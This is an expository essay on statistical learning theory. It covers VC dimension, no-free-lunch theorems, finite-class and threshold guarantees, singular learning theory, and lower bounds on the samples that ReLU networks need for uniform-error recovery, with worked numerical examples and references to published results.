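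A real network has a fixed size, so with an ordinary activation function it is not a universal approximator. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) argues that it is reasonable to treat practical networks as virtually infinite, since they are often large enough to fit any labels on their training data. Whether a network can do this depends on its size and the size of the data set. A network that can fit any labels on 50,000 images might be unable to do so on 50 million.

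### Why counting parameters can mislead

Counting a class's adjustable numbers is not always a reliable way to measure its freedom, but it works well for straight lines that divide a plane into two labeled sides. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, explains this with the VC dimension, a standard measure of capacity. A class shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible assignment of two labels to them, and its VC dimension is the largest number of points it can shatter. Lines in a plane can shatter three suitably placed points but no set of four. With n inputs, flat boundaries have VC dimension n + 1, which is also the number of weights, including the constant.

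Burges then gives a counterexample due to Levin and Denker. The class has a single parameter, α, and labels a number x by the sign of sin(αx). Its VC dimension is infinite. To label the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on in any desired way, set

α = π(1 + the sum of 10ⁱ over every point 10⁻ⁱ labeled −1)

For the labels −1, +1, −1 on the first three points, this gives α = π(1 + 10 + 1,000) = 1,011π. The values of αx are 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π. Subtracting multiples of 2π leaves 1.1π, 0.11π and 1.011π, whose sines are negative, positive and negative, matching the labels.

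*Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* proves that this works for any number of points. At the point 10⁻ʲ, terms with i larger than j add whole cycles, which do not affect the sine. The term with i = j, present only if the label is −1, adds exactly π and reverses the sign. The remaining terms add a positive amount too small to change the sign again. It is just as easy to find another α that fits the same data. Both α = 1,011π and α = 11,011π give the three labels above, but their labels at 0.0001 are opposite.

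But the points must be suitably placed. Burges shows that no α gives the labels +1, +1, −1, +1 at inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4. Up to multiples of 2π, the first three labels require α to lie between π/3 and π/2, which puts 4α between 4π/3 and 2π, where the sine is negative. Infinite VC dimension requires only that the class shatter some set of points of every size, so it does not guarantee a fit to every data set.

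A single parameter can hold this much information because a real number has infinitely many digits. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, uses the digits to store an entire data set. To store 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5, for instance, write them in binary as 0.11, 0.01 and 0.10 and join their digits to get 0.110110, which is 0.84375 in decimal. Its first two binary digits give the first value. Multiplying by 4 and dropping the whole part shifts the digits two places, so the next value moves to the front. Boué turns this procedure into a smooth formula,

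f(x) = sin²(2ˣᵗ arcsin √α)

where x = 0, 1, 2, … numbers the data values and t is the number of binary digits kept for each. Storing 1,000 values with eight binary digits each takes an α with about 2,400 decimal digits. Boué expects no useful predictions from the formula, because α merely records the data without compressing them.

On a computer with fixed precision, this trick works for only a small number of points, because a single 32-bit parameter cannot produce every labeling of more than 32 points. The number of bits therefore limits capacity even when the number of parameters does not.

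Neural networks of fixed size can also have infinite capacity if they use an artificial activation function that makes them universal at that size. With a function that Pinkus and Maiorov constructed, networks with n inputs are universal with only 2n + 1 units in the first hidden layer and 4n + 3 in the second (21 and 43 for ten inputs). *Surprising Properties of Two-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* derives infinite VC dimension from a similar theorem. For any labeling of a finite set of distinct points, some continuous function matches the labels, and some network of the fixed size approximates that function closely enough to have the right sign at each point. These networks can therefore shatter every such set, which the sine family cannot do. With ordinary activation functions, a network of fixed size has finite capacity, which Sterkenburg and colleagues note is related to the number of weights.

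Equal parameter counts can mislead in applied work too. *Theory as data compression* (2026) compares expected utility, a standard theory of choice under risk, with a competing theory that has the same number of parameters. The competitor is more flexible and can often fit noisy choices better than expected utility does, even when expected utility generated them. AIC and BIC, two common scores that penalize a model for each parameter, penalize both theories equally, so they select the wrong one when the competitor fits better.

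### The objection that the rivals are contrived

The existence argument refutes only the claim that a good fit leaves a single explanation, and one rival is enough for that, even an implausible one. For example, a function that equals 0, 1 and 2 at inputs 0, 1 and 2 but jumps to 100 at 1.5 fits those three measurements exactly, though someone who had made them would have little reason to believe in it. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the existence of such alternatives trivial. Estimating how likely a learner is to return one requires separate evidence about the learner and the problem.

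Burges describes two learners that can fit the same training data in different ways. A nearest-neighbor classifier gives each new input the label of the closest training example. The "notebook classifier" records the labels of the training examples and gives all other inputs a single fixed label. Both can fit any training data, as long as no input appears with two different labels and the notebook has enough room. Nearest-neighbor classifiers can predict well, but the notebook classifier is wrong half the time on new inputs if the two labels are equally common. The existence argument applies equally to both, so it cannot explain why one predicts better.

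Calling a rival contrived also requires a standard of simplicity, and different standards can disagree. Counting hidden units does not separate the line f(x) = x from the network F above, because each needs two units to cover the whole number line. Weight size does separate them. If we leave out the biases and rescale each unit to make its weights as small as possible, the squared weights add up to 4 for the line, 8 for F, and about 1,580 for the rival that reaches 100 at 1.5. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* argues that generalization comes from controlling the size of the weights, not their number, which would count heavily against that last rival.

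But the size of the weights depends on the input representation. Zhang and colleagues fitted a collection of handwritten digits exactly, using the solution with the smallest weights. When they transformed the images with wavelets before fitting, the size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390, while test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

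## How the set of candidates changes as data are added

When the function class stays fixed, a new example can only remove exact candidates, because any function that fits the longer list of examples also fits the shorter one. We can measure the remaining set by the number of candidates or by how much their predictions differ, and one can shrink without the other. For example, the number can fall by an enormous factor while the remaining candidates still disagree on every unseen input, or it can stay infinite while they come to agree almost everywhere.

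### Counting yes/no functions

A function that takes ten bits and returns yes or no has 1,024 possible inputs, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions, or about 10³⁰⁸. If the class contains all of them, each new example removes exactly half of the remaining candidates. After 1,000 distinct examples, only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the functions remains, but 24 inputs are still unseen, which leaves 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, candidates.

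The surviving functions still provide no information about the correct outputs for the 24 unseen inputs. Changing a surviving function's output for one unseen input produces another surviving function, so for each unseen input, exactly half of them output yes and half output no. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that this is why learners need bias. A learner that treats all consistent functions alike can classify only the inputs it has already seen.

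Restricting the learner to a smaller class of rules can change this. Suppose it considers only conjunctions, which output yes when certain bits are on and certain others are off. A conjunction can require each of the ten bits to be on, require it to be off or ignore it, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules, plus one that always outputs no. Now suppose the correct output is yes for both 1111100000 and 1000011111. These inputs share only their first bit, so the only conjunctions that fit are "the first bit is on" and the rule that always outputs yes. Both output yes on all 512 inputs whose first bit is on, although the learner has seen only two of them. Without this restriction, the same two examples leave 2¹⁰²² candidates, which split evenly between yes and no on every unseen input. The two conjunctions agree only because the learner assumes that the true rule is a conjunction, and their shared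 output can be wrong if it isn't.

### No-free-lunch theorems

Every method of breaking ties fails on some target. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove this for a learner that sees n examples from a set of 2n equally likely inputs. For any input the learner has not seen, all the possible labelings of the set can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only at that input. Both labelings in a pair give the learner the same data, so it returns the same function for both and is wrong at that input for exactly one of them. Averaged over all labelings, the learner is wrong on half of the unseen inputs. At least half of all the inputs are unseen, so its average error is at least 1/4, and some labeling must be at least as bad as the average. For that target, the learner has a probability of at least 1/7 of returning a function with an error of 1/8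 or more. With 100 examples and 1,000 possible inputs, the average error is at least 45%.

The target on which one learner fails may be easy for another, and a learner whose class contains only that target will always get it right. The theorem therefore does not show that any particular problem is hard, or that all learners are equally good at the problems people care about. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) concludes from such results only that a procedure working from data alone must have some inductive bias. Many standard algorithms take a function class as well as data, and the paper argues that they can be justified relative to the choice of class.

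### A guarantee for finite classes

If the class is finite and contains the true rule, enough examples will probably eliminate every inaccurate function. Let |H| be the number of functions in the class, and call a function bad if its average error is greater than ε. A bad function gives the right answer on a random example with probability at most 1 − ε, so it fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad functions, so the probability that at least one of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εn). This is no greater than δ when

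n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With this many examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every remaining candidate has an error of at most ε. The learner can then return any of them. For the conjunctions on ten bits, 312 examples are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

For the class of all functions on ten bits, the formula gives 7,144 examples even with the looser tolerance ε = 0.1, about seven times the 1,024 possible inputs. A uniform random sample of that size misses about one input on average. The guarantee therefore holds because the learner has seen the correct output for nearly every input.

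The formula also applies to neural networks, because computers store weights with limited precision. A network with a million 16-bit weights can compute at most 2^(16,000,000) functions, a number whose natural logarithm is about 11.1 million. With ε and δ both at 0.01, the formula requires 1.1 billion examples. With 50,000 examples, it limits the error to at most 222, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the classes used in deep learning are so large that bounds of this kind become vacuous. A tighter calculation alone would not fix this, because the construction of Zhang and colleagues can fit 50,000 training images and still misclassify every test image.

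A preference among the functions can do some of the work of a smaller class. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses a bound that gives each function h a weight P(h), chosen before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of h exceeds its training error by at most

√[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Functions with short descriptions can receive large weights. If a trained network compresses to 8,000 bits, then with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, its true error is at most about 24 percentage points above its training error, however many parameters it has. But this weighting does not remove any functions from the candidate set. Functions with long descriptions may still fit the data perfectly, and the bound places no useful limit on their error.

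### A threshold on a line

The candidate set can also shrink when the class is infinite, if we measure the set by its width. Suppose that a mango is good whenever its softness is below some threshold between 0 and 1, and that all degrees of softness are equally common. The class contains one function for each possible threshold. A threshold fits the data if it lies between the softest good mango and the firmest bad one. Infinitely many thresholds fit, however many mangoes the shopper has tried.

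The gap gets narrower as mangoes are added. The probability that none of n mangoes lies within distance t below the true threshold is (1 − t)ⁿ. Integrating this over t gives an average distance of about 1/n to the nearest mango on that side. The same is true on the other side, so the average gap is about 2/n, or 0.02 after 100 mangoes and 0.0002 after 10,000. The candidates disagree only about mangoes in the gap, and any particular softness other than the true threshold will eventually fall outside it.

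Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version of this for any distribution of softness. With ln(2/δ)/ε examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every threshold that fits them has an error of at most ε. For ε = δ = 0.01, 530 examples are enough, even though the class of thresholds is infinite.

### VC dimension and universal classes

Thresholds are easy to learn because they can label a set of points in only a few ways. No threshold can label the softer of two mangoes good and the firmer one bad. The class of thresholds can therefore shatter one point but not two, so its VC dimension is 1. On n points with different softness, thresholds produce only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible labelings.

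Other classes with finite VC dimension have a similar limit. The Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma shows that a class of VC dimension v can label n points in at most (en/v)ᵛ ways when n is greater than v + 1. Rectangles in the mango square with sides parallel to the axes have a VC dimension of 4, so they can label 1,000 points in at most about 2 × 10¹¹ of the about 10³⁰¹ possible ways. The proof for infinite classes uses this count in place of |H|. The number of examples that guarantees an error of at most ε is then roughly proportional to v/ε, apart from a logarithmic factor and the dependence on δ.

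The guarantee fails when the VC dimension is infinite. A class that shatters a set of 2n points can label them in every possible way, so the no-free-lunch argument applies within the class. Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, shows that this happens at every n for a universal class, because such a class shatters every finite set of distinct points when the sign of the output determines the label. For any sample size n, there is therefore a distribution and a target in the class for which the learner has a probability of at least 1/7 of being wrong at least 1/8 of the time.

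But the difficult target can differ for each sample size. If the target stays fixed while the data grow, the learner's error may still fall to zero.

### Letting the class grow with the data

One way to learn from a universal class is to divide it into a sequence of larger and larger classes, each with finite VC dimension, such as networks of width 1, 2, 3 and so on. Structural risk minimization selects the function with the smallest sum of training error and a penalty that increases with the capacity of the class and decreases as data are added. It therefore tends to select functions from small classes when there are few examples, and can select from larger classes as examples accumulate.

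For example, a polynomial in one variable can classify points on a line by its sign. Classifiers of degree at most k have VC dimension k + 1, while the class of all polynomial classifiers has infinite VC dimension. A target whose label changes three times along the line needs degree 3 and a class of VC dimension 4. A target whose label changes 99 times needs degree 99 and a class of VC dimension 100, which requires roughly 25 times as many examples. The learner doesn't need to know the degree, but without it nobody can say in advance how many examples will be enough.

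Learners exist even for targets that belong to no class in the sequence, which the networks can only approximate. The statistician Charles Stone proved in 1977 that nearest-neighbor voting is universally consistent, meaning that its error approaches the lowest achievable level for every distribution, if the number of neighbors voting grows without limit but more slowly than the number of examples. However, there is no guaranteed rate. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) explains that for any learner and any sequence of numbers falling to zero, however slowly, some distribution keeps the learner's error above the sequence at infinitely many sample sizes. One such sequence is 1 divided by the number of digits in the number of examples, which does not reach 0.01 until the number of examples has 100 digits.

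Bousquet and colleagues show that, apart from trivial cases, the error can fall at only three rates when the class contains functions with errors arbitrarily close to zero: exponentially, in proportion to 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly. These rates apply to each distribution separately, and the constants can differ between distributions. Finite classes have exponential rates because, with enough data, every function with a positive error is very unlikely to fit all the data. Thresholds have the 1/n rate. Arbitrarily slow rates occur when the class can keep labeling larger and larger sets of new points in every way, whatever labels came before. Universal classes can do this because they shatter every finite set. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, extend the theory to noisy labels and find four possible rates, one of which is arbitrarily slow.

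A learner can be consistent without its candidate set shrinking. In the class of all functions, Burges's notebook classifier, which only memorizes labels, remains a candidate at every sample size. Nearest-neighbor voting succeeds because of how it chooses its answers, even though much worse functions remain in the set.

### Limiting the slope

Limiting how steep the functions can be shrinks the whole candidate set. Suppose the data include an exact value at an input p and no function in the class has a slope steeper than L. At a distance r from p, each candidate differs from the known value by at most Lr, so any two candidates differ by at most 2Lr. In the earlier example with outputs 0, 1 and 2 at inputs 0, 1 and 2, a slope limit of 2 keeps every candidate between 1 and 2 at x = 1.5. The function that reached 100 there is no longer in the class. At x = 3, one unit beyond the data, the candidates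 range from 0 to 4.

Suppose the unit cube of d input variables is divided into n equal cells, with n^(1/d) cells along each side, and one measurement is taken at the center of each. Let the slope limit mean that changing every coordinate by at most r changes the output by at most Lr. Each coordinate of an input is then within half a cell width of the same coordinate of the nearest center, so the width of the candidate set is at most L·n^(−1/d) everywhere. If the true function is constant, the width reaches this value at the corners of the cells.

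For L = 1, reducing the width to 0.1 takes 10 measurements with one input variable, 100 with two and ten billion with ten. With d input variables, halving the width takes 2ᵈ times as many measurements, or 1,024 times as many when d is 10. Random inputs leave some larger gaps, so the width shrinks more slowly, by a logarithmic factor. The learner also has to know L. If the true function is steeper than L allows, the data may eventually rule out every function in the class.

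### Dimension in the space of weights

The same data can look much less restrictive when we consider a network's weights instead of its answers. Suppose a network has p weights and one numerical output. Each example then gives one equation that the weights must satisfy for an exact fit. A smooth equation usually reduces the dimension of the solution set by one, so n examples should leave a set of dimension p − n. Cooper (2018) proved this in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* for networks with smooth activation functions and more weights than examples. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) gives the dimension as p − bn for networks with b outputs.

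The theorem may hold only after a tiny change to the data, and it doesn't guarantee that an exact fit exists. The equation w₁² + w₂² = y illustrates both limitations. When y is slightly above 0, the solutions form a small circle, which has dimension 1, as expected for two weights and one equation. At y = 0 there is only one solution, and when y is negative there are none. Cooper shows that an exact fit exists if the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples and the activation function is suitable.

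Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 1,649,402 weights on 50,000 images. For a smooth network of the same size with one output, the exact fits would form a set of dimension 1,599,402, so the examples would remove only 3% of the dimensions. With ten outputs per image, the dimension would be 1,149,402.

If the network only has to give the right class, adding data does not reduce the dimension of the set of suitable weights, which stays at p as long as any suitable weights exist. This is because when the score for the correct class is strictly higher than the others, any sufficiently small change to the weights leaves it higher. The dimension also stays at p when a numerical output only has to be within some tolerance of the target.

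The dimension can also remain positive after the data have determined the function. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) considers unlimited data from a network of the minimum width needed to compute a function. In a wider network, the weights that compute the same function form a connected set of positive dimension. For example, two hidden units with identical input weights can divide one output weight between them in infinitely many ways. In an experiment where a network of width 4 generated the data, all 50 networks of width 10 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. The formula p − n does not apply because the data are not generic, but come from a function that the network can compute exactly. Once some examples have determined that function, further ones add no constraint.

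### Volume and the learning coefficient

In the p-dimensional space of weights, a set with fewer than p dimensions has no volume, just as a curve has no area. Measuring volume therefore requires a tolerance, ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings whose loss under the true data distribution is within ε of the minimum. If the loss rises quadratically in every direction from a single best setting, these settings form a ball-like region with a radius proportional to √ε, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(p/2).

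Neural networks usually have directions in which the weights can change without affecting the loss, so their volume scales differently with ε. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for such models, shows that for small ε the volume is proportional to ε^λ, sometimes multiplied by a power of ln(1/ε), where λ is called the learning coefficient. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives λ = p/2 for regular models, where the quadratic approximation holds, and λ ≤ p/2 for neural networks.

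Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, illustrate this with two losses, each depending on two weights. The loss w₁² + w₂² is zero only at one point and has λ = 1. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero whenever either weight is zero and has λ = 1/4. If both weights lie between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 0.0001 admits about 0.008% of settings for the first loss and 19% for the second. Dividing the tolerance by 10,000 divides the admitted volume by 10,000 for the first loss but only by about ten for the second.

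How the volume changes with the amount of data depends on how the tolerance should change. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) take the tolerance to be proportional to 1/n, because n examples do not justify finer distinctions. The volume law then implies that the volume shrinks in proportion to n^(−λ), apart from powers of ln n. The same exponent appears in Bayesian statistics. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives a formula for the probability of the data averaged over all weight settings. The ratio of this average to the probability under the true weights also falls in proportion to n^(−λ), apart from powers of ln n.

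For a regular model with a million weights, λ is 500,000, so ten times as much data divides the volume by 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. If λ were 1,000, it would divide the volume by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. λ can also differ between regions of weight space. If two regions fit equally well and have λ values of 10 and 12, ten times as much data increases the ratio of the first region's volume to the second's a hundredfold.

Researchers can only estimate λ for a large transformer. Urdshals and colleagues compared such estimates with how far they could compress language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters before the loss rose by a set amount. Models with larger estimates were generally harder to compress, as the theory predicts. This supports λ as a measure of complexity, but the volume law holds only in the limit of small tolerances and large samples.

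### Candidates that differ only outside the support

More data from the same source cannot separate functions that differ only on inputs the source never produces. Suppose f is the true rule, and let q be the probability that f and another function g give different answers on a random input from the source. Then g matches all of n examples with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.001, that probability is about 37% for 1,000 examples and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 examples. If q is zero, the probability is 1 for any number of examples.

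The two pixel rules of Aaronson and colleagues are an example, but a small change to the source would separate them. If one photograph in a hundred had a yellow pixel, 500 photographs would eliminate the wrong rule with more than 99% probability.

The guarantees for finite classes and for finite VC dimension do not cover inputs outside the support of the distribution that supplied the examples, because they bound only the average error under that distribution. A function can have zero average error and still be wrong at every input outside the support.

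A restriction on the class can limit this disagreement. Suppose that inputs lie between 0 and 1 but never between 0.4 and 0.6, the true function is constant, and the slope limit is 1. Unlimited data determine the function everywhere except in the gap. At 0.5, which is 0.1 from the nearest possible example, a candidate can be up to 0.1 above or below the true value. The width there is therefore 0.2, and only examples from inside the gap or a stricter slope limit can reduce it.

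### Rashomon sets with a fixed tolerance

A Rashomon set contains all the models in a class whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best. If the tolerance stays fixed as data are added, the set does not shrink to a single function.

In the mango example, suppose the true threshold is 0.5. Since all degrees of softness are equally common, a threshold's error is its distance from 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.05, every threshold from 0.45 to 0.55 is acceptable, a range of width 0.1. The thresholds that fit a million examples exactly would typically span only about 0.000002.

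With limited data, we can compute only training errors, so the set we find may be somewhat larger or smaller than the one defined by true errors. Suppose the training error of every threshold is within 0.01 of its true error. Then every threshold whose training error is within 0.05 of the lowest has a true error within 0.07 of the lowest, and the set includes every threshold whose true error is within 0.03 of the lowest. Its width is therefore between 0.06 and 0.14. As the sample grows, the training errors approach the true errors and the width settles at 0.1. The same argument works for any class with finite VC dimension, except where many models lie exactly at the edge of the tolerance. Volume behaves the same way, because V(ε) does not depend on n when ε is fixed.

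Whether the tolerance should shrink as data are added depends on its purpose. A tolerance that allows for sampling error can shrink. For a model with an error rate of 10%, the standard error of the measured error rate is 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 test examples and 0.03 with a million. But a bank may not care about a difference of half a percentage point in accuracy between two credit models. Both then remain acceptable even after unlimited data have shown which is more accurate.

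## How many samples it takes to be right at every input

Besides limiting the slope, we can shrink the candidate set by assuming that the target is itself a neural network of known size, or that small networks approximate it well. For ReLU networks, this assumption is enough to keep the average error low with a moderate number of samples. Keeping the error low at every input can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

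### Recovery from point samples

*Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) treats learning as recovering a function from point samples. The learner knows the target belongs to some class. It picks m inputs, receives the target's exact value at each, and returns a function. Any rule for turning the m values into a function counts as an algorithm, however long it takes to run, so a lower limit on m applies to stochastic gradient descent and every other training method that works from such values. An algorithm's worst-case error is its largest error over all targets in the class.

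The lowest possible worst-case error depends on the width of the candidate set, meaning the largest distance between any two candidates. Suppose two candidates are a distance D apart. They give the learner the same data, so it returns the same function for both, and that function must be at least D/2 away from one of them. No algorithm can therefore guarantee an error below half the width. But a learner that returns any candidate has an error of at most the width, since the target is a candidate too. In *Approximation of Functions*, Krieg and Ullrich (2026) describe such a learner as optimal up to a factor of two.

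To do better, the learner has to return the center of the candidate set. *Reduced Order Modeling and Applications to Inverse State Estimation* notes that this center is hard to find when the class has a complicated shape. For uniform error, though, the center is simply the function whose value at each input is halfway between the candidates' highest and lowest values there.

For example, if the slope is at most 1 and n samples are equally spaced on a circle of circumference 1, the candidate set is at most 1/n wide. Krieg and Ullrich show that the best guaranteed uniform error is then 1/(2n). They use the term "fooling function" for a function that is zero at every sample but large elsewhere. The lower bounds for networks also rely on fooling functions.

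### Fast approximation without fast recovery

Grohs and Voigtlaender study functions that ReLU networks approximate at a given rate α. A function belongs to their class if, for every n, some network with at most n nonzero weights stays within n^(−α) of it everywhere. When α is 2, using ten times as many weights lowers this error limit by a factor of 100. The error falls more slowly with the number of samples than with the number of weights, whereas for polynomials it falls essentially as quickly with samples as with coefficients.

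Suppose that the weights have bounded size and the networks have at most L layers, counting the output as a layer, with L at least 3. Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that the best guaranteed uniform error from m samples falls roughly like m^(−β), where

β = (1/d) · α / (α + ⌊L/2⌋)

Here d is the number of input variables and ⌊L/2⌋ is L/2 rounded down. β is below 1/d for every α, so a uniform error of ε takes at least on the order of ε^(−d) samples. With ten input variables, α = 2 and L = 3, β is 1/15. Halving the error takes about 1.4 times as many weights but 32,768 times as many samples. If depth is unlimited, β is zero, and no algorithm can guarantee that the error falls as any power of the number of samples.

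### An explicit count

These rates leave out constants, so they do not give the number of samples for a particular problem. Berner and colleagues supply one. Their theorem covers any class that contains all ReLU networks with d input variables, L layers, width at most 3d and no weight larger than c in size. To guarantee a uniform error of 1/1024, an algorithm needs at least

(2 · c^L · (3d)^(L−2))^d

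samples. For c = 2 and L = 3, this is (48d)^d.

| Input variables | Weights in the largest network | Minimum number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 48 |
| 2 | 67 | 9,216 |
| 3 | 136 | 2,985,984 |
| 5 | 346 | about 8 × 10¹¹ |

The tolerance of 1/1024 is very strict for this class. With five input variables, the largest network can produce outputs as high as 10,862, which is more than ten million times the tolerance. For a general tolerance ε, the theorem's minimum number of samples is (3d/(64ε))^d, where d is the number of input variables. With five input variables and ε = 0.1, the minimum is only 71.

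The number of samples needed could be much higher than the minimum. Berner and colleagues also give an algorithm that always succeeds, but with two input variables and a tolerance of 1/1024, their guarantee requires about 3.5 × 10¹¹ samples, while the minimum is 9,216. They conjecture that both figures can be improved.

### Bumps that the samples miss

The lower bounds rest on a version of the ReLU bump for several input variables. It has to be zero outside a small box, which takes two hidden layers. Li, Grohs and Petersen (2024), in *The sampling complexity of learning invertible residual neural networks*, describe a simple one. For each coordinate xᵢ of the input, two units form a tent centered at zᵢ:

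Tᵢ = ReLU(M(xᵢ − zᵢ) + 1) − ReLU(2M(xᵢ − zᵢ))

The tent equals 1 at zᵢ and is zero or negative at any distance of 1/M or more. One unit in the second layer combines the tents:

ReLU(T₁ + … + T_d − (d − 1))

At the center every tent equals 1, and so does the result. If any coordinate is 1/M or more from its center, its tent is zero or negative and the others add up to at most d − 1, so the result is zero. With ten input variables, the bump uses 21 hidden units.

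The box can be wide and still contain no samples. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, show this by centering a cube with sides of length ½N^(−1/d) on each of N samples in the unit cube. Together the cubes fill at most half of the unit cube, so a point picked at random has at least an even chance of lying outside all of them. A bump that extends ¼N^(−1/d) from such a point in each coordinate is zero at every sample.

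With a million samples, such a bump extends 0.00000025 to each side if there is one input variable and 0.063 if there are ten. If its slope along each coordinate can be at most 1, its height is at most 0.00000025 with one variable but can reach 0.063 with ten. The bump, its negative and the zero function all fit the million samples.

Choosing each sample based on the earlier ones does not avoid the problem. If the target is the zero function, every value the learner receives is zero, so its rule fixes all m inputs in advance. A bump that misses those inputs produces the same values, so the learner makes the same choices. Random choices don't help either. Grohs and colleagues use a bump with a random position and sign. Wherever the samples are, the bump misses them at least half the time, and the learner then has no information about the bump's sign.

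Stricter limits on the weights make the bump lower, which can greatly reduce the minimum number of samples at a given tolerance. Suppose that, instead of limiting each weight to 2, we require the squares of the weights in each layer to add up to at most 4, and likewise for the biases. For five input variables and a tolerance of 1/1024, the minimum falls from about 8 × 10¹¹ samples to 45. But it still grows like ε^(−5) as the tolerance ε shrinks, reaching about 4 × 10¹⁶ at a tolerance of one millionth. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that under strict limits the exponential growth appears only at very small tolerances.

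The growth also persists in other architectures. Li and colleagues studied invertible residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input and has a slope below 1, so the step can be undone. A sufficiently low bump satisfies this condition, and the number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of input variables. They found the same for a convolutional version. Abdeljawad and Grohs (2023) reached a similar result in *Sampling Complexity of Deep Approximation Spaces* for networks that use the square of the ReLU.

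### Average error

Missing a bump completely may matter for the uniform error but have almost no effect on the average error. In the example with a million samples and ten input variables, the box fills about one billionth of the unit cube, so an input drawn uniformly at random from the cube will almost never land on the bump.

Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that, for the root-mean-square error, some algorithm achieves a rate of at least 1/(2 + 2/α), or comes arbitrarily close to it, regardless of the number of input variables. For α = 2 the rate is 1/3, so halving the error takes about eight times as many samples, compared with 32,768 times for the uniform error in the earlier example. The result does not guarantee that the algorithm runs in a reasonable time. Berner and colleagues note that, for networks of a given size, standard learning theory gives sample requirements for this kind of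 error that grow only polynomially with the number of input variables.

Average and uniform error are the two ends of one scale. Raise the size of the error at each input to a power p, average over all inputs, and take the p-th root. This gives the mean absolute error for p = 1 and the root-mean-square error for p = 2. As p increases, the largest errors count for more, and in the limit only the uniform error remains. Grohs and colleagues prove that, for the classes that Grohs and Voigtlaender studied, the rate can never exceed

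1/p + 1/d

The first term comes from the volume of the bump, which shrinks like 1/N as samples are added. The second comes from its height, which has to fall as the box gets narrower because the class limits how steep the bump can be.

For the root-mean-square error with ten input variables, the rate is at most 0.6. Halving the error therefore takes at least about 3.2 times as many samples, however well networks approximate the target. The earlier bound by Grohs and Voigtlaender allowed a rate of up to 1.5. As the number of input variables grows, the new limit approaches 1/2, the rate at which averaging random samples reduces error. Grohs and colleagues leave open whether this limit can be lowered further.

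The result also extends to operators, which take a whole function as input. One such operator turns the initial temperatures along a rod into the temperatures an hour later. Scientists train networks called neural operators to approximate operators like this, because solving the underlying equations can be slow. An input function has infinitely many degrees of freedom, so the term 1/d disappears and the rate is at most 1/p. For uniform error over a compact set of input functions, the rate is zero.

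### Experiments with trained networks

The idea of a gap between theory and practice comes from experiments in Adcock and Dexter's *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation* (2020). They trained ReLU networks of many sizes on samples of known functions, usually no more than about 1,000 per function. They repeated each test with 20 random sets of samples and compared the root-mean-square errors with those of a polynomial method.

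One target was a very smooth function of eight variables:

f(x) = exp(−(cos x₁ + … + cos x₈)/64)

The networks never got more than three digits right, while the polynomials got nearly eight. Networks can approximate such functions as well as polynomials can, so their size was not the obstacle. The samples contained enough information, since the polynomial method succeeded with them. The bump argument therefore does not explain the networks' failure, which must come from how training selected among the networks that fit the samples.

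The networks did better on other targets. On a less smooth function of eight variables, the polynomials had an error of about 0.02, and the best networks had about a fifth of that error. On a function of two or four variables that jumps from 0 to 1 across a flat boundary, the polynomial method did not converge, though the networks reached at most two digits of accuracy.

Trained networks can also develop bumps. Adcock and Dexter show a network with 20 hidden layers of 200 units that fitted noiseless samples of a one-variable function to a training loss of 5 × 10⁻⁷ but still had a sharp spike near x = 0.2334. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of a similar one-variable function, and its largest error was far above its average error.

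Berner and colleagues then did 8,640 training runs, each fitting a network to samples of a target network with random weights. The targets had one or three input variables, and the number of samples ranged from 100 to 100,000. The largest errors stayed clearly above the average ones, and with one input variable they also seemed to stop falling as samples were added. For the hardest of 40 targets with 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027, about 11 times the mean absolute error of 0.00024, because the target had spikes between the samples. This shows that random networks can have features that samples miss, but a target picked for its difficulty does not show how common those features are.

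### Knowing more about the target

These worst-case lower bounds show that each algorithm fails on at least one target. Berner and colleagues leave open whether it would fail on most targets in the class. Someone who knows more about the target can use a smaller class, to which the bounds may not apply.

For example, m samples determine any polynomial in one variable of degree less than m. If the target is known to be close to such a polynomial, a learner can fit the polynomial first and then write it as a network. Adcock and Dexter prove that a network architecture and training procedure based on this idea can match the accuracy of their polynomial method with the same number of samples. This procedure is very different from ordinary deep learning, because most of the weights are fixed before training begins. The network also does poorly on targets that polynomials approximate badly, such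 as functions with jumps.

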